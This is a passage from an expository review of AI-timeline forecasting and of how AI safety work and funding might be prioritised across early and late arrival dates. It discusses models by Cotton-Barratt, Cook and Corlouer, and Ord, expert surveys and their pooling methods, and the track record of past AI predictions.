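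Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that working on one problem is not several orders of magnitude more valuable than working on the other, so an unusually good project on one is often better than a typical project on the other. Based on the models, he also thought that work on late arrival is useful mainly for drawing in more people and should be designed with that in mind.

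The estimates behind the 3.3 varied a great deal:

| Ratio | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate | First model's answer if only this ratio changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 2.6 to 26 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 |
| Total effort, late to early | 1.4 | 10 | 30 | 0.46 to 9.9 |

The first model gives 0.12 when all three ratios take their lowest values and 153 when all take their highest. The second model ranges from 0.17 to 17. These extremes combine different people's answers, and perhaps nobody would have defended all of those answers at once. The last column is more informative because it shows that changing the probability or the relevance alone never reverses the result, but changing the total effort does. Early work is ahead only if the late problem will receive more than about three times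 as much effort.

Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the assumption about returns also matters. If the value of an extra unit were inversely proportional to the square root of total effort instead of the total itself, the factor of 10 would shrink to about 3.2, and the first model would favor early and late arrival almost exactly equally.

The window in the worked example puts more weight on early arrival than those researchers did. It gives a 30% chance of onset in the first 20 years and 60% in the 50 years after that, an early-to-late ratio of 0.5. With the other medians unchanged, the first model gives 7.5 and the second 1.5, so early work comes out ahead in both.

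Not all the money should go to early arrival, even at a ratio of 7.5, because each extra dollar spent there lowers the value of the next. In the first model, a ratio of 3.3 means that effort on early arrival should grow to 3.3 times its planned total if effort on late arrival stays the same. At that point, the next dollar is equally valuable on either. The right choice for one person therefore depends on how much effort everyone else puts into each.

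### How fast to spend

Cotton-Barratt's models estimate the value of one extra unit of work today. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) worked out a spending plan for the whole period up to arrival.

Cook and Corlouer imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder can save it at interest or spend it on research, which shows how to make advanced AI safe, and influence, which gives safety-minded people some say over what AI developers do. Spending a lot at once is inefficient, because doubling a year's research budget produces only about 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the influence budget produces only about 1.15 times as much new influence. They assume that research loses 3% of its value a year and that influence loses half its value in under three years, since new companies may overtake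 the ones where the funder has a say.

Research and influence together determine how prepared the funder is, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. Extra preparation achieves little at the bottom of the curve and a great deal in the middle, then little again near the top. Because the funder does not know the arrival date, the model adds up the results over all possible dates:

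overall chance of success = ∫ *p*(*t*) × *Q*(*t*) × e^(−*dt*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the arrival distribution, *Q*(*t*) is the chance of success if AI arrives at time *t*, and *d* is a discount rate of 2% a year, which mainly accounts for the chance that some other catastrophe makes the work pointless. Optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, then gives the spending plan that maximizes this total.

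The best plan depends on the median arrival date and on how hard success is. Cook and Corlouer define the easy, medium and hard cases by the chance of success if AI had arrived in 2022, which they set at 25%, 10% and 4%. The funder should spend these shares of its money each year, on average, between 2022 and 2030:

| Difficulty | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
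| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

By their estimate, AI safety funders were then spending at most 3% a year.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median arrival date is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains the reversal. Someone facing a hard problem starts on the flat part of the curve, where modest sums achieve little. If there is enough time, it is better to let the money grow until there is enough to reach the steep part. With a 2030 median, there is little time for the money to grow.

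Getting the spending rate right also matters much more in some cases than in others. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best plan multiplies the chance of success by at least 1.39 in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 1.02 in the hard case with a 2050 median.

If a funder expects AI soon but considers early arrival hopeless, the model only occasionally supports saving for a late arrival. In Cook and Corlouer's example of such a case, the chance of success starts at 0.1% and the discount rate is very low. Preparing for an early arrival can make sense even with a median arrival date of 2050, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly becoming more expensive. The funder then has an opportunity that later funders will not have, as in Cotton-Barratt's argument.

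Cook and Corlouer also add a late warning, which they call a fire alarm. If the funder learns the date six months ahead and can spend 10% of its money in that time, the chance of success improves by 36%. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it improves by 56%. In the main results, the prospect of a warning makes the funder spend more beforehand, perhaps because existing research and influence make last-minute money more effective. Cook later built a version in which last-minute money buys as much as earlier money, and there he expected a warning to reduce early spending. A late warning is a reason to save only if money can still achieve a lot in the final months.

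That later version also draws nearly all the inputs at random from plausible ranges. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan spent about 8% a year until 2030 and about 6% afterwards. Cook based these figures on few samples and called them preliminary.

The inputs date from 2022. The model starts with $4 billion for AI safety, which at first grows by 20% a year. Cook derived that sum from about $32 billion of wealth linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money. More than half of that wealth was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed a few weeks after the work came out. Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of the model's roughly 40 inputs.

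Better inputs would not fix some of the model's limits. It largely ignores research that other people pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness, especially if AI arrives late. It also assumes that spending cannot change the arrival date, and its solving method does not always find the best plan. The arrival distribution starts from zero, so it gives AI very little chance of arriving in the next few years. Cook and Corlouer say of a second model, which uses the same kind of distribution, that a real chance of arrival in those years would inevitably raise the initial spending rate.

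The exact percentages are therefore not much use to a funder today. The pattern in the table is more likely to hold, because it comes from the time available and the shape of the curve. Spending should be faster when the median arrival date is nearer, especially when the problem is hard.

### Planning for the whole window

In March 2026 Ord returned to the subject in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. His median date for transformative AI (AI that changes civilisation) was now 2038, and his 80% interval ran from 3 to 100 years away. He wanted plans to cover the whole interval and no longer recommended ordering work around one expected date.

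Part of his advice is to hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, since that is when the world would be least prepared. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival. One forecast can support both criticisms because, as Cotton-Barratt's first model shows, an extra person is worth less on a problem that already has plenty of people.

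People preparing for late arrival should also expect a changed world. If AI arrives in 2035, the United States will have a president whom nobody can yet name. Today's leading AI companies may be gone because a bubble burst, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from regulation. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. Those preparing for late arrival should rely less on the details of today's technology and politics, and be more open to measures that would fail now. Ord also suggests that they compromise less with those now in power and avoid statements that would discredit them if AI took another decade to arrive.

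He also defends slow projects, such as founding a research field, taking a PhD or rising through a government department. He used to think there was no time to write another book. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. The book would be too late in that case, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value. A five-year project is the better choice if, ignoring the risk that AI comes first, it would be more than 1.25 times as good as a quick one (1 ÷ 0.8).

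The 80% is probably a little high, because it gives a book published one year before AI the same value as one published thirty years before. Ord also notes that AI safety has fewer people now than it will have later, which makes quick, direct work more valuable now. This is sometimes a stronger reason against a slow project than the risk of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for these factors.

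With a shorter forecast, a slow project has to be better to be worth choosing, but the method of comparison stays the same. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues gives a 35–65% chance of human-expert-level AI before 2028. Under that forecast, the book would keep at most 35–65% of its value, so it would have to be at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as good as the quick alternative. Ord said in an interview in July 2026 that some slow projects have 10 or 100 times the impact of quick ones, and these could lose half their value or more and still be the better choice.

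In the same interview, he warned against choosing the plan that one is least likely to regret. Someone who spends four years on a project that AI then makes obsolete will feel like a "chump", but that does not show that the decision was wrong. Cotton-Barratt noted the opposite worry in 2015. If early arrival has a 1% chance, it will almost certainly not happen, and afterwards it will look as if it never could have. Few people want to spend twenty years on work that will probably look foolish. Fear of regret can put people off preparing for either date, depending on which failure they find easier to picture, so it is a poor guide to how much effort each deserves.

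Ord wants the group as a whole to hedge between early and late arrival, not every person in it. Someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years should take it, and someone well placed to act this year should do that.

### Probabilities, leverage or transfer?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agreed with much of *Broad Timelines* but argued in a comment that most people should still focus on early arrival. He thinks early arrival is more likely than Ord does, with perhaps a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated in under five years. He also thinks a given amount of effort does more good when aimed at early arrival, because fewer people are doing such work, less will have changed by the time it matters, and the danger is greater. He expects this work to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late, whereas work aimed at late arrival tends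 to be less useful if AI arrives early.

A small calculation shows how much each of these claims matters. Let a unit of late-focused work achieve 1 if AI arrives after five years and nothing if it arrives sooner. A unit of early-focused work achieves *L* if AI arrives within five years, and a fraction *t* if it arrives later. *L* stands for leverage and *t* for transfer. Early-focused work is better on average if

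*L* > (chance of late arrival ÷ chance of early arrival) × (1 − *t*)

| Share of value that early-focused work keeps if AI is late | Leverage needed at Ord's odds (20% early) | Leverage needed at Greenblatt's odds (50% early) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.25 |

The leverage needed differs by a factor of four between the two forecasts. Part of the gap between them may not be a real disagreement, because Greenblatt's figure is for the automation of AI research, which could happen before AI transforms the world.

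How much early-focused work would still help if the threat arrived late can matter just as much. If it keeps three-quarters of its value, even someone with Ord's odds should prefer it as soon as it has any extra leverage. Ord's 2014 claim that early research may lose nine-tenths of its value weighs against early-focused work, but he was thinking of a threat decades away. Cook and Corlouer guessed that 1% to 30% of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI did not come until around 2050. If research loses relevance at a steady rate, their guess implies that about 19% to 65% would still be useful after ten years. Greenblatt's claim is therefore much more plausible if "late" means the 2030s than if it means 2060.

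Early-focused work can also do harm if AI comes late. Another commenter objected that Anthropic and other AI companies use the possibility of early arrival to justify building more powerful systems, supposedly so that someone careful leads the field. If that speeds up AI development, *t* could be negative. Greenblatt had already said that people who focus on early arrival should keep such downsides in mind, though he thought they were usually small.

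Leverage is more open to disagreement than either of the others. In Cotton-Barratt's first model, it is the relevance ratio times the effort ratio, which comes to 15 at the medians. A leverage of 15 would favour early work at anyone's odds in the table. But leverage could be anything from 0.7 to 90 across the researchers' estimates, which all date from when the field was far smaller.

A more recent attempt is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a rough research note from January 2026. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It points out that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well, so two contributors separately estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. Both rated it highest for 2035, about 30–50% better than for 2027 and 55–90% better than for 2045. They think arrival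 in 2027 makes it more likely that a handful of people seize control, while arrival in 2045 gives authoritarian governments more influence.

On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point if AI came in 2035 would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if it came in 2027 to do as much good. According to the note, experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once plausibly meet that condition. Funders probably do not, because large sums take years to spend well. For people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, the note tentatively favours focusing on late arrival, because humanity is then more likely to avoid a takeover.

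The estimates are fragile, and the contributors say they might have ranked 2027 first if they had made them on another day. But the distinction between kinds of work would explain much of the dispute. The counterargument Greenblatt found most appealing was that much of the effort should go into improving the future, and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He accepted neither claim, but was very unsure. He and Ord may therefore both be giving sound advice, but to different people.

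### Buying more time

Michael Dickens, who also commented on the essay, disputed Ord's view that the AI safety community already hedges strongly against early arrival. He thinks the community puts too much effort into making AI systems safe and too little into delaying them. The sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to make it safe in time, and the stronger the case for delay.

His earlier essay *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (2025) makes the argument about problems that would remain even if AI systems did what their makers wanted, such as misuse, mass unemployment and the welfare of the AIs. Some of these involve philosophical questions on which he sees little progress in 300 years, so he does not expect research to settle them in ten. He compares several approaches, including stopping at human-level AI and using it to work on the remaining problems,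 and concludes that pausing frontier development is the best.

The calculations above cannot be used to evaluate delaying the threat, because in all of them the arrival date stays the same whatever people do. Delay would help many projects at once. In the example window, pushing every possible arrival date back by a year would cut the chance of being late from 30% to 28% for any 20-year project that starts today. It would also give a planner who had chosen the wrong project more time to switch.

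Such a delay would be hard to achieve. Cook and Corlouer expected that funders could do little to postpone AI, particularly if it was coming soon. Ord is more hopeful. In his July interview, he argued for a moratorium on superintelligence and said that the United States and China could eventually agree not to build it. Dickens doubts that a pause is achievable or would necessarily help, but he doubts the alternatives more.

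## What surveys and individual forecasts say about when advanced AI will arrive

Ord and Greenblatt give different advice partly because they start from different odds of early arrival. Seismologists can estimate the odds of an earthquake from past earthquakes, but advanced AI has never arrived, so forecasts of when it will arrive depend on people's judgement. Surveys collect these judgements from hundreds or thousands of researchers, and some individuals publish their own probability distributions.

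### From answers to a pooled curve

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, runs the best-known series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports its 2023 survey, whose 2,778 respondents had all published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year.

Everyone who got a timing question gave three pairs of dates and probabilities. Half of them saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and filled in how many years it would take for a milestone to become that likely. The other half saw dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves:

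pooled chance of arrival by year *t* = (*P*₁(*t*) + *P*₂(*t*) + … + *P*ₙ(*t*)) ÷ *n*

Here *P*₁(*t*) is the first respondent's chance of arrival by year *t*, and *n* is the number of respondents.

The two forms of the question produce different curves, although they should produce the same one. One milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years among people who filled in dates, and after 34 years among people who filled in probabilities. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

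The fitting step matters much less. A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers and usually cannot pass through three points, so it misrepresents some answers. In one example from Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gives 99.98%. But when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly, the pooled result hardly changed.

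The method used to pool individual forecasts makes a large difference. Suppose three respondents put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 2%, 5% and 80%. The mean is 29% and the median is 5%. AI Impacts uses the mean, while Adamczewski uses the median, though he has very little confidence that it is better. For every milestone he examined, the median gave lower chances than the mean in the early years and higher chances later, which narrows the forecast window.

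A planner who worries about early arrival should probably prefer the mean to the median. The mean is the right choice if each respondent is equally likely to have the right forecast, whereas the median does not depend on how high the highest answers are. However, the mean barely changes when an answer falls from 1% to 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds is more sensitive to that difference. It pools 1% and 10% to about 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% to 1.0%, while the ordinary mean gives roughly 5% both times. But with this method a single answer of 0% can reduce the pooled chance to zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

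Averaging the dates works even worse than averaging the probabilities. When AI Impacts asked in how many years the automation of every occupation would be 90% likely, the median answer was 100 years, but a few people wrote enormous numbers that raised the mean to about a million years.

Adamczewski's results show how far the published window depends on such decisions:

| What the curve describes | How he pooled it | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
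|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | Mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Machines can do every occupation | Mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

All three rows come from the same survey. (Grace and colleagues put the middle date in the second row at 2116.)

### The surveys in order

In early polls, few computer scientists expected human-level AI soon. In 1972, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 of them how long it would take, and the most common answer was more than 50 years. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those voting said machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

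Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, review those polls and report a larger one of their own. In 2012 and 2013, they invited about 550 people to take part and received 170 responses. They asked when a machine would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. These dates are 9, 27 and 62 years after 2013, close to the 10, 30 and 70 years in the worked example.

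The 2040 figure depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and 72 of the 170 responses came from people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a goal most AI researchers were not then pursuing. Their median was 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. One of these groups was the 100 most-cited AI authors, of whom 29 replied. The 90% date would be later if it included the 28 people who answered "never" when asked for it.

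AI Impacts ran the first survey in its series in 2016, with 352 researchers, and the median date for HLMI was 2061. The later date does not necessarily mean that researchers had become more sceptical since Müller and Bostrom's survey. HLMI requires machines to be better than people at every task, while Müller and Bostrom asked about machines as good as a typical person at most jobs. Half of the AI Impacts respondents also got a form of the question that produces later dates, whereas Müller and Bostrom only asked people to fill in dates. In 2023, the median answers to the fill-in form were 5, 20 and 50 years for HLMI, or 2028, 2043 and 2073. Those are close to Müller and Bostrom's dates, even though the definition was stricter and a decade had passed.

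The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and their median forecast was 2060, almost the same as in 2016. In the worked example of a forecast window, the median moves later as years pass if nothing else is learned. The nearly unchanged survey median therefore suggests that researchers had become slightly more optimistic about the speed of progress over those six years.

Then, in a single year, the median fell by 13 years to 2047, and the date with a 10% chance moved from 2029 to 2027. The new survey took place in autumn 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts had also widened the sample from two venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. New wording can't explain the fall either, since AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods describes the questions as almost identical from one survey to the next.

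Expectations about particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 had earlier forecast dates in the second and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year. Most of those tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the 13-year shift in the general forecast looks large by comparison, and may partly reflect a change of mood about AI as a whole.

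The answers are not fully consistent with each other either. The pooled forecast gave AI an even chance of solving long-standing open problems in mathematics by 2050, three years later than the date for doing every task.

Another survey followed in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that forecast dates moved earlier again. The survey predates the coding agents of late 2025, which changed many forecasters' minds.

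### Every task or every occupation

In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered one about the "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the median dates were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had a similar gap, and in 2022 the date for full automation was 2164.

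The answers from people who filled in probabilities show the difference before any curve-fitting:

| Question | Years ahead | Median answer | Mean answer | Range without the top and bottom 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10 | 10% | 18% | 0–50% |
| Every task | 20 | 30% | 35% | 4–75% |
| Every task | 40 | 50% | 55% | 10–95% |
| Every occupation | 10 | 0% | 6% | 0–10% |
| Every occupation | 20 | 2% | 12% | 0–30% |
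| Every occupation | 50 | 10% | 25% | 0–60% |

If a planner began 20 years of preparation in 2023, the mean answers about tasks would imply a 35% chance of finishing too late, and those about occupations would imply a 12% chance. The wording of one survey question could therefore almost triple the estimated risk that a planner uses to decide whether to start.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of hard cases may have made them more cautious. They may also have pictured physical work, or allowed for the time companies would take to adopt the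 machines, though they were instructed to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

That last misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey question did not require deployment.

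Adamczewski treats the two questions as different wordings of one and would publish a single combined forecast, partly because readers otherwise see only the earlier date. He checked 20 papers that cite the survey and found that seven gave at least one of the two results. Six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks.

Combining them, though, gives a median of 2073, which is decades from what either group said, and a planner can't tell from that date how much the answers depended on the question. Adamczewski himself notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable". Someone deciding when to prepare would probably do better to keep the two curves separate and check whether the decision depends on which one is used.

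### Why the windows are wide

A pooled forecast can be wide even if every contributor is certain. If one forecaster is sure that advanced AI will arrive in 10 years and another is sure it will take 50, their average gives even odds to each date. Two forecasters who both think the dates equally likely would produce the same average. A planner might narrow the window now in the first case by working out which forecaster has the better argument, but would need new evidence in the second, where the forecasters agree.

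Real forecasts of AI combine both kinds of width. Individual forecasters are themselves very uncertain, as the 80% intervals of Kokotajlo and Ord show. Windows for superintelligence can be wider still. A comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports that in January 2026, the 80% intervals of two AI Futures Project members were 2027 to 2195 for Kokotajlo and 2028 to 2165 for Eli Lifland.

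Forecasters also disagree with one another. In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, of when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. The three distributions had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlapped a good deal even though their medians were very different. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Erdil's median for automating all remote work is now 2045, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030.

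Ord thinks this disagreement is a reason for each person to hold a wide distribution, because someone with a narrow one has to believe that equally well-informed people who disagree are very unlikely to be right. He suggests that averaging the three forecasts from 2023 would be a respectable choice. The argument is weaker if some forecasters know more than others, but so far there is little evidence about which ones do.

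Respondents to the large surveys disagree widely. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents in effect gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of full automation by 2048. Some of that range comes from differences in question wording, so it overstates how much people would disagree if they all answered the same question. Respondents seem not to realise how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked 671 of them how far their view of the timing of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

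Published graphs can also hide how much respondents disagree. AI Impacts draws a 95% confidence band around its pooled curve. The band shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, and it is narrow because thousands of people took part. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole graph.

Differences in definition also widen the range of forecasts. Sarma and colleagues conclude that these differences explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still forecast very different dates.

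### How far the dates have moved

Forecasts have changed so quickly that a forecast window should carry the date it was made. Ord reproduces a graph by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in which the average Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI falls from about 50 years away to about 5 over five years. The passing of time explains at most 5 years of that 45-year drop. The rest reflects new evidence and changes of mind, and perhaps changes in who was forecasting.

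Forecast dates have moved both earlier and later. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) follows 15 forecasts, mostly by named individuals who had published at least two each. Most moved earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025 several moved later, including those by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the Metaculus community, and only one, by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, moved earlier. Between January and April 2026, every forecast that changed moved earlier. FutureSearch admits that some of the definitions match only loosely, but this affects the size of a change more than its direction.

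FutureSearch also points out that good forecasters should not be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. If someone gives a 30% chance of arrival by 2030 but expects to give 40% in six months, they already have reason to say 40% today. A good forecaster can still revise in the same direction many times if the news keeps surprising them in that direction.

Some forecasts seem to have shifted more than the new evidence warranted. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and expected it to take a decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new ones, Karpathy compared their arrival to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Yet an Epoch AI index that combines about 40 ability tests shows roughly steady progress from September 2024 onwards, two to three times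 as fast as before. On that measure, AI progress did not slow while forecasters were pushing their dates back.

Sarma and colleagues find it reassuring that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. This agreement is some evidence for earlier dates, but weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. Survey respondents and market traders read the same news and use the same AI models, so a single impressive release can shift all their forecasts.

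### Surveys from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters" who have strong records in forecasting contests. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May. It defines AGI as AI that beats nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

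The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If so, the expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates leave out the possibility that it takes longer or never happens. Multiplying by 80% puts that possibility back, and gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is then around 2057, not 2050. (Combining median answers to separate questions in this way is only approximate.)

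The question also depends on what the panel will agree on, and a majority might recognise AGI only some time after it arrives. Similar wording led to a reporting error in an earlier survey, where the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected it after criticism, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. The two figures can differ widely, because someone who is certain that progress will be slow might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

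Other groups give much earlier dates. The 59 respondents to *Survey of AI safety leaders* answered in February 2026, before a small meeting on existential risk. Participants in a 2025 forecasting survey, which the AI Futures Project discusses in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, had the earliest median of all:

| Who answered | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the 2025 forecasting survey | AI better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
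| AI safety leaders | AI able to do over 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | AGI as defined above | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI as defined above | 2050, if before 2100 |

Different definitions probably do not explain most of the gap between 2033 and 2050. The safety leaders' milestone includes physical jobs, and some of the leaders said this pushed their dates later. The institute's definition excludes physical work but is stricter in other ways, since it covers every non-physical occupation and compares AI with the best professionals.

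A more likely explanation is who took part. A commenter on the safety leaders' survey pointed out that people who think AGI is far off have less reason to make a career of AI safety. The same problem affects the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*. It reports that most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years, but 93% of all respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

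The safety leaders' answers also look more certain than they are. The middle half of their median dates for AGI fall between 2031 and 2036, but that range measures how closely their best guesses agree. Each person's own distribution is much wider. The 48 who also gave a date for a 25% chance had a median of 2030 for it, only three years before the median for even odds.

### Whether the spread can be trusted

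The surveys show fairly well how much informed opinion varies, but they cannot show whether that opinion is calibrated, that is, whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues warn that these researchers may lack general forecasting skill and knowledge of the economic and political influences on progress. Surveying more researchers would not correct an error that most of them share.

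Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and Sarma and colleagues note that AGI forecasting has none. Forecasts of smaller events are a partial substitute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

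## How long-range forecasts have held up

Nobody can check within a working life whether forecast windows of 10 to 70 years are well calibrated. A single outcome would be weak evidence, because even a good forecaster's 80% intervals miss one time in five. It takes roughly thirty outcomes to distinguish, with some confidence, a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the outcome 80% of the time from one whose intervals contain it only 60% of the time.

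The evidence is therefore indirect. Some old forecasts gave dates that have passed, and forecasters have predicted smaller events a year or two ahead. A few forecasters have publicly revised their long-range windows often enough to show how stable those windows are.

### Sixty years of predicted dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old AI forecasts. It uses 257 predictions about AI dating back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if someone had given a range. The study can therefore show where people's best guesses fell, but not whether their ranges were too narrow.

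Predictions of when AI would arrive commonly differed by fifty years. Even so, about a third of them put its arrival 16 to 25 years after they were made. One popular explanation is that forecasters favor this range because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too far off to prove them wrong during their career. Another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, fit the predictions poorly. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test it fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

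Armstrong and Sotala also reported, mistakenly, that experts and non-experts made nearly identical guesses, which suggested that expertise was worthless here. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that their spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. They had used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, and five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title and noted that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

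Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who had made them:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These percentages come from small samples, but the groups clearly differ. The clustering remains, mainly among futurists and people trying to build AGI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the data, also shows that the dates in public statements are about a decade earlier than those in surveys of similar people. People who expect AI soon probably have more reason to say so publicly, so a planner who relies on quoted predictions will get a sample skewed toward early dates.

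Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012. Armstrong and Sotala found that these looked much like the others, and took this as a sign that the newer ones would probably fail too. But only predictions that named an early enough date could have failed by then, so the fifteen were bound to include few with distant dates. It is also not absurd to keep predicting that AI is twenty years away. Someone in 1960 who believed in a constant hazard rate with a 20-year median would have given a 16% chance that AI would still not exist in 2012, so its absence that year was unlikely under the forecast but does not refute it.

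The six predictions in the cleaned data from before 1980 were more clearly wrong. All of them put AI less than 30 years away, which was too early. Researchers as a whole were less hopeful. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that Donald Michie's 1972 poll was more pessimistic than those six statements.

A few later predictions have held up better. In 1999 Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, has given even odds of it by 2028. Both compared the growth of computing power with the human brain. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits this method with a surprisingly good record. That may be partly hindsight, since some of the many scattered guesses were bound to look good by now. Moravec used the same method in 1988 to predict a date of 2010, which he then changed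 to 2040.

### How one input can move a window by a decade

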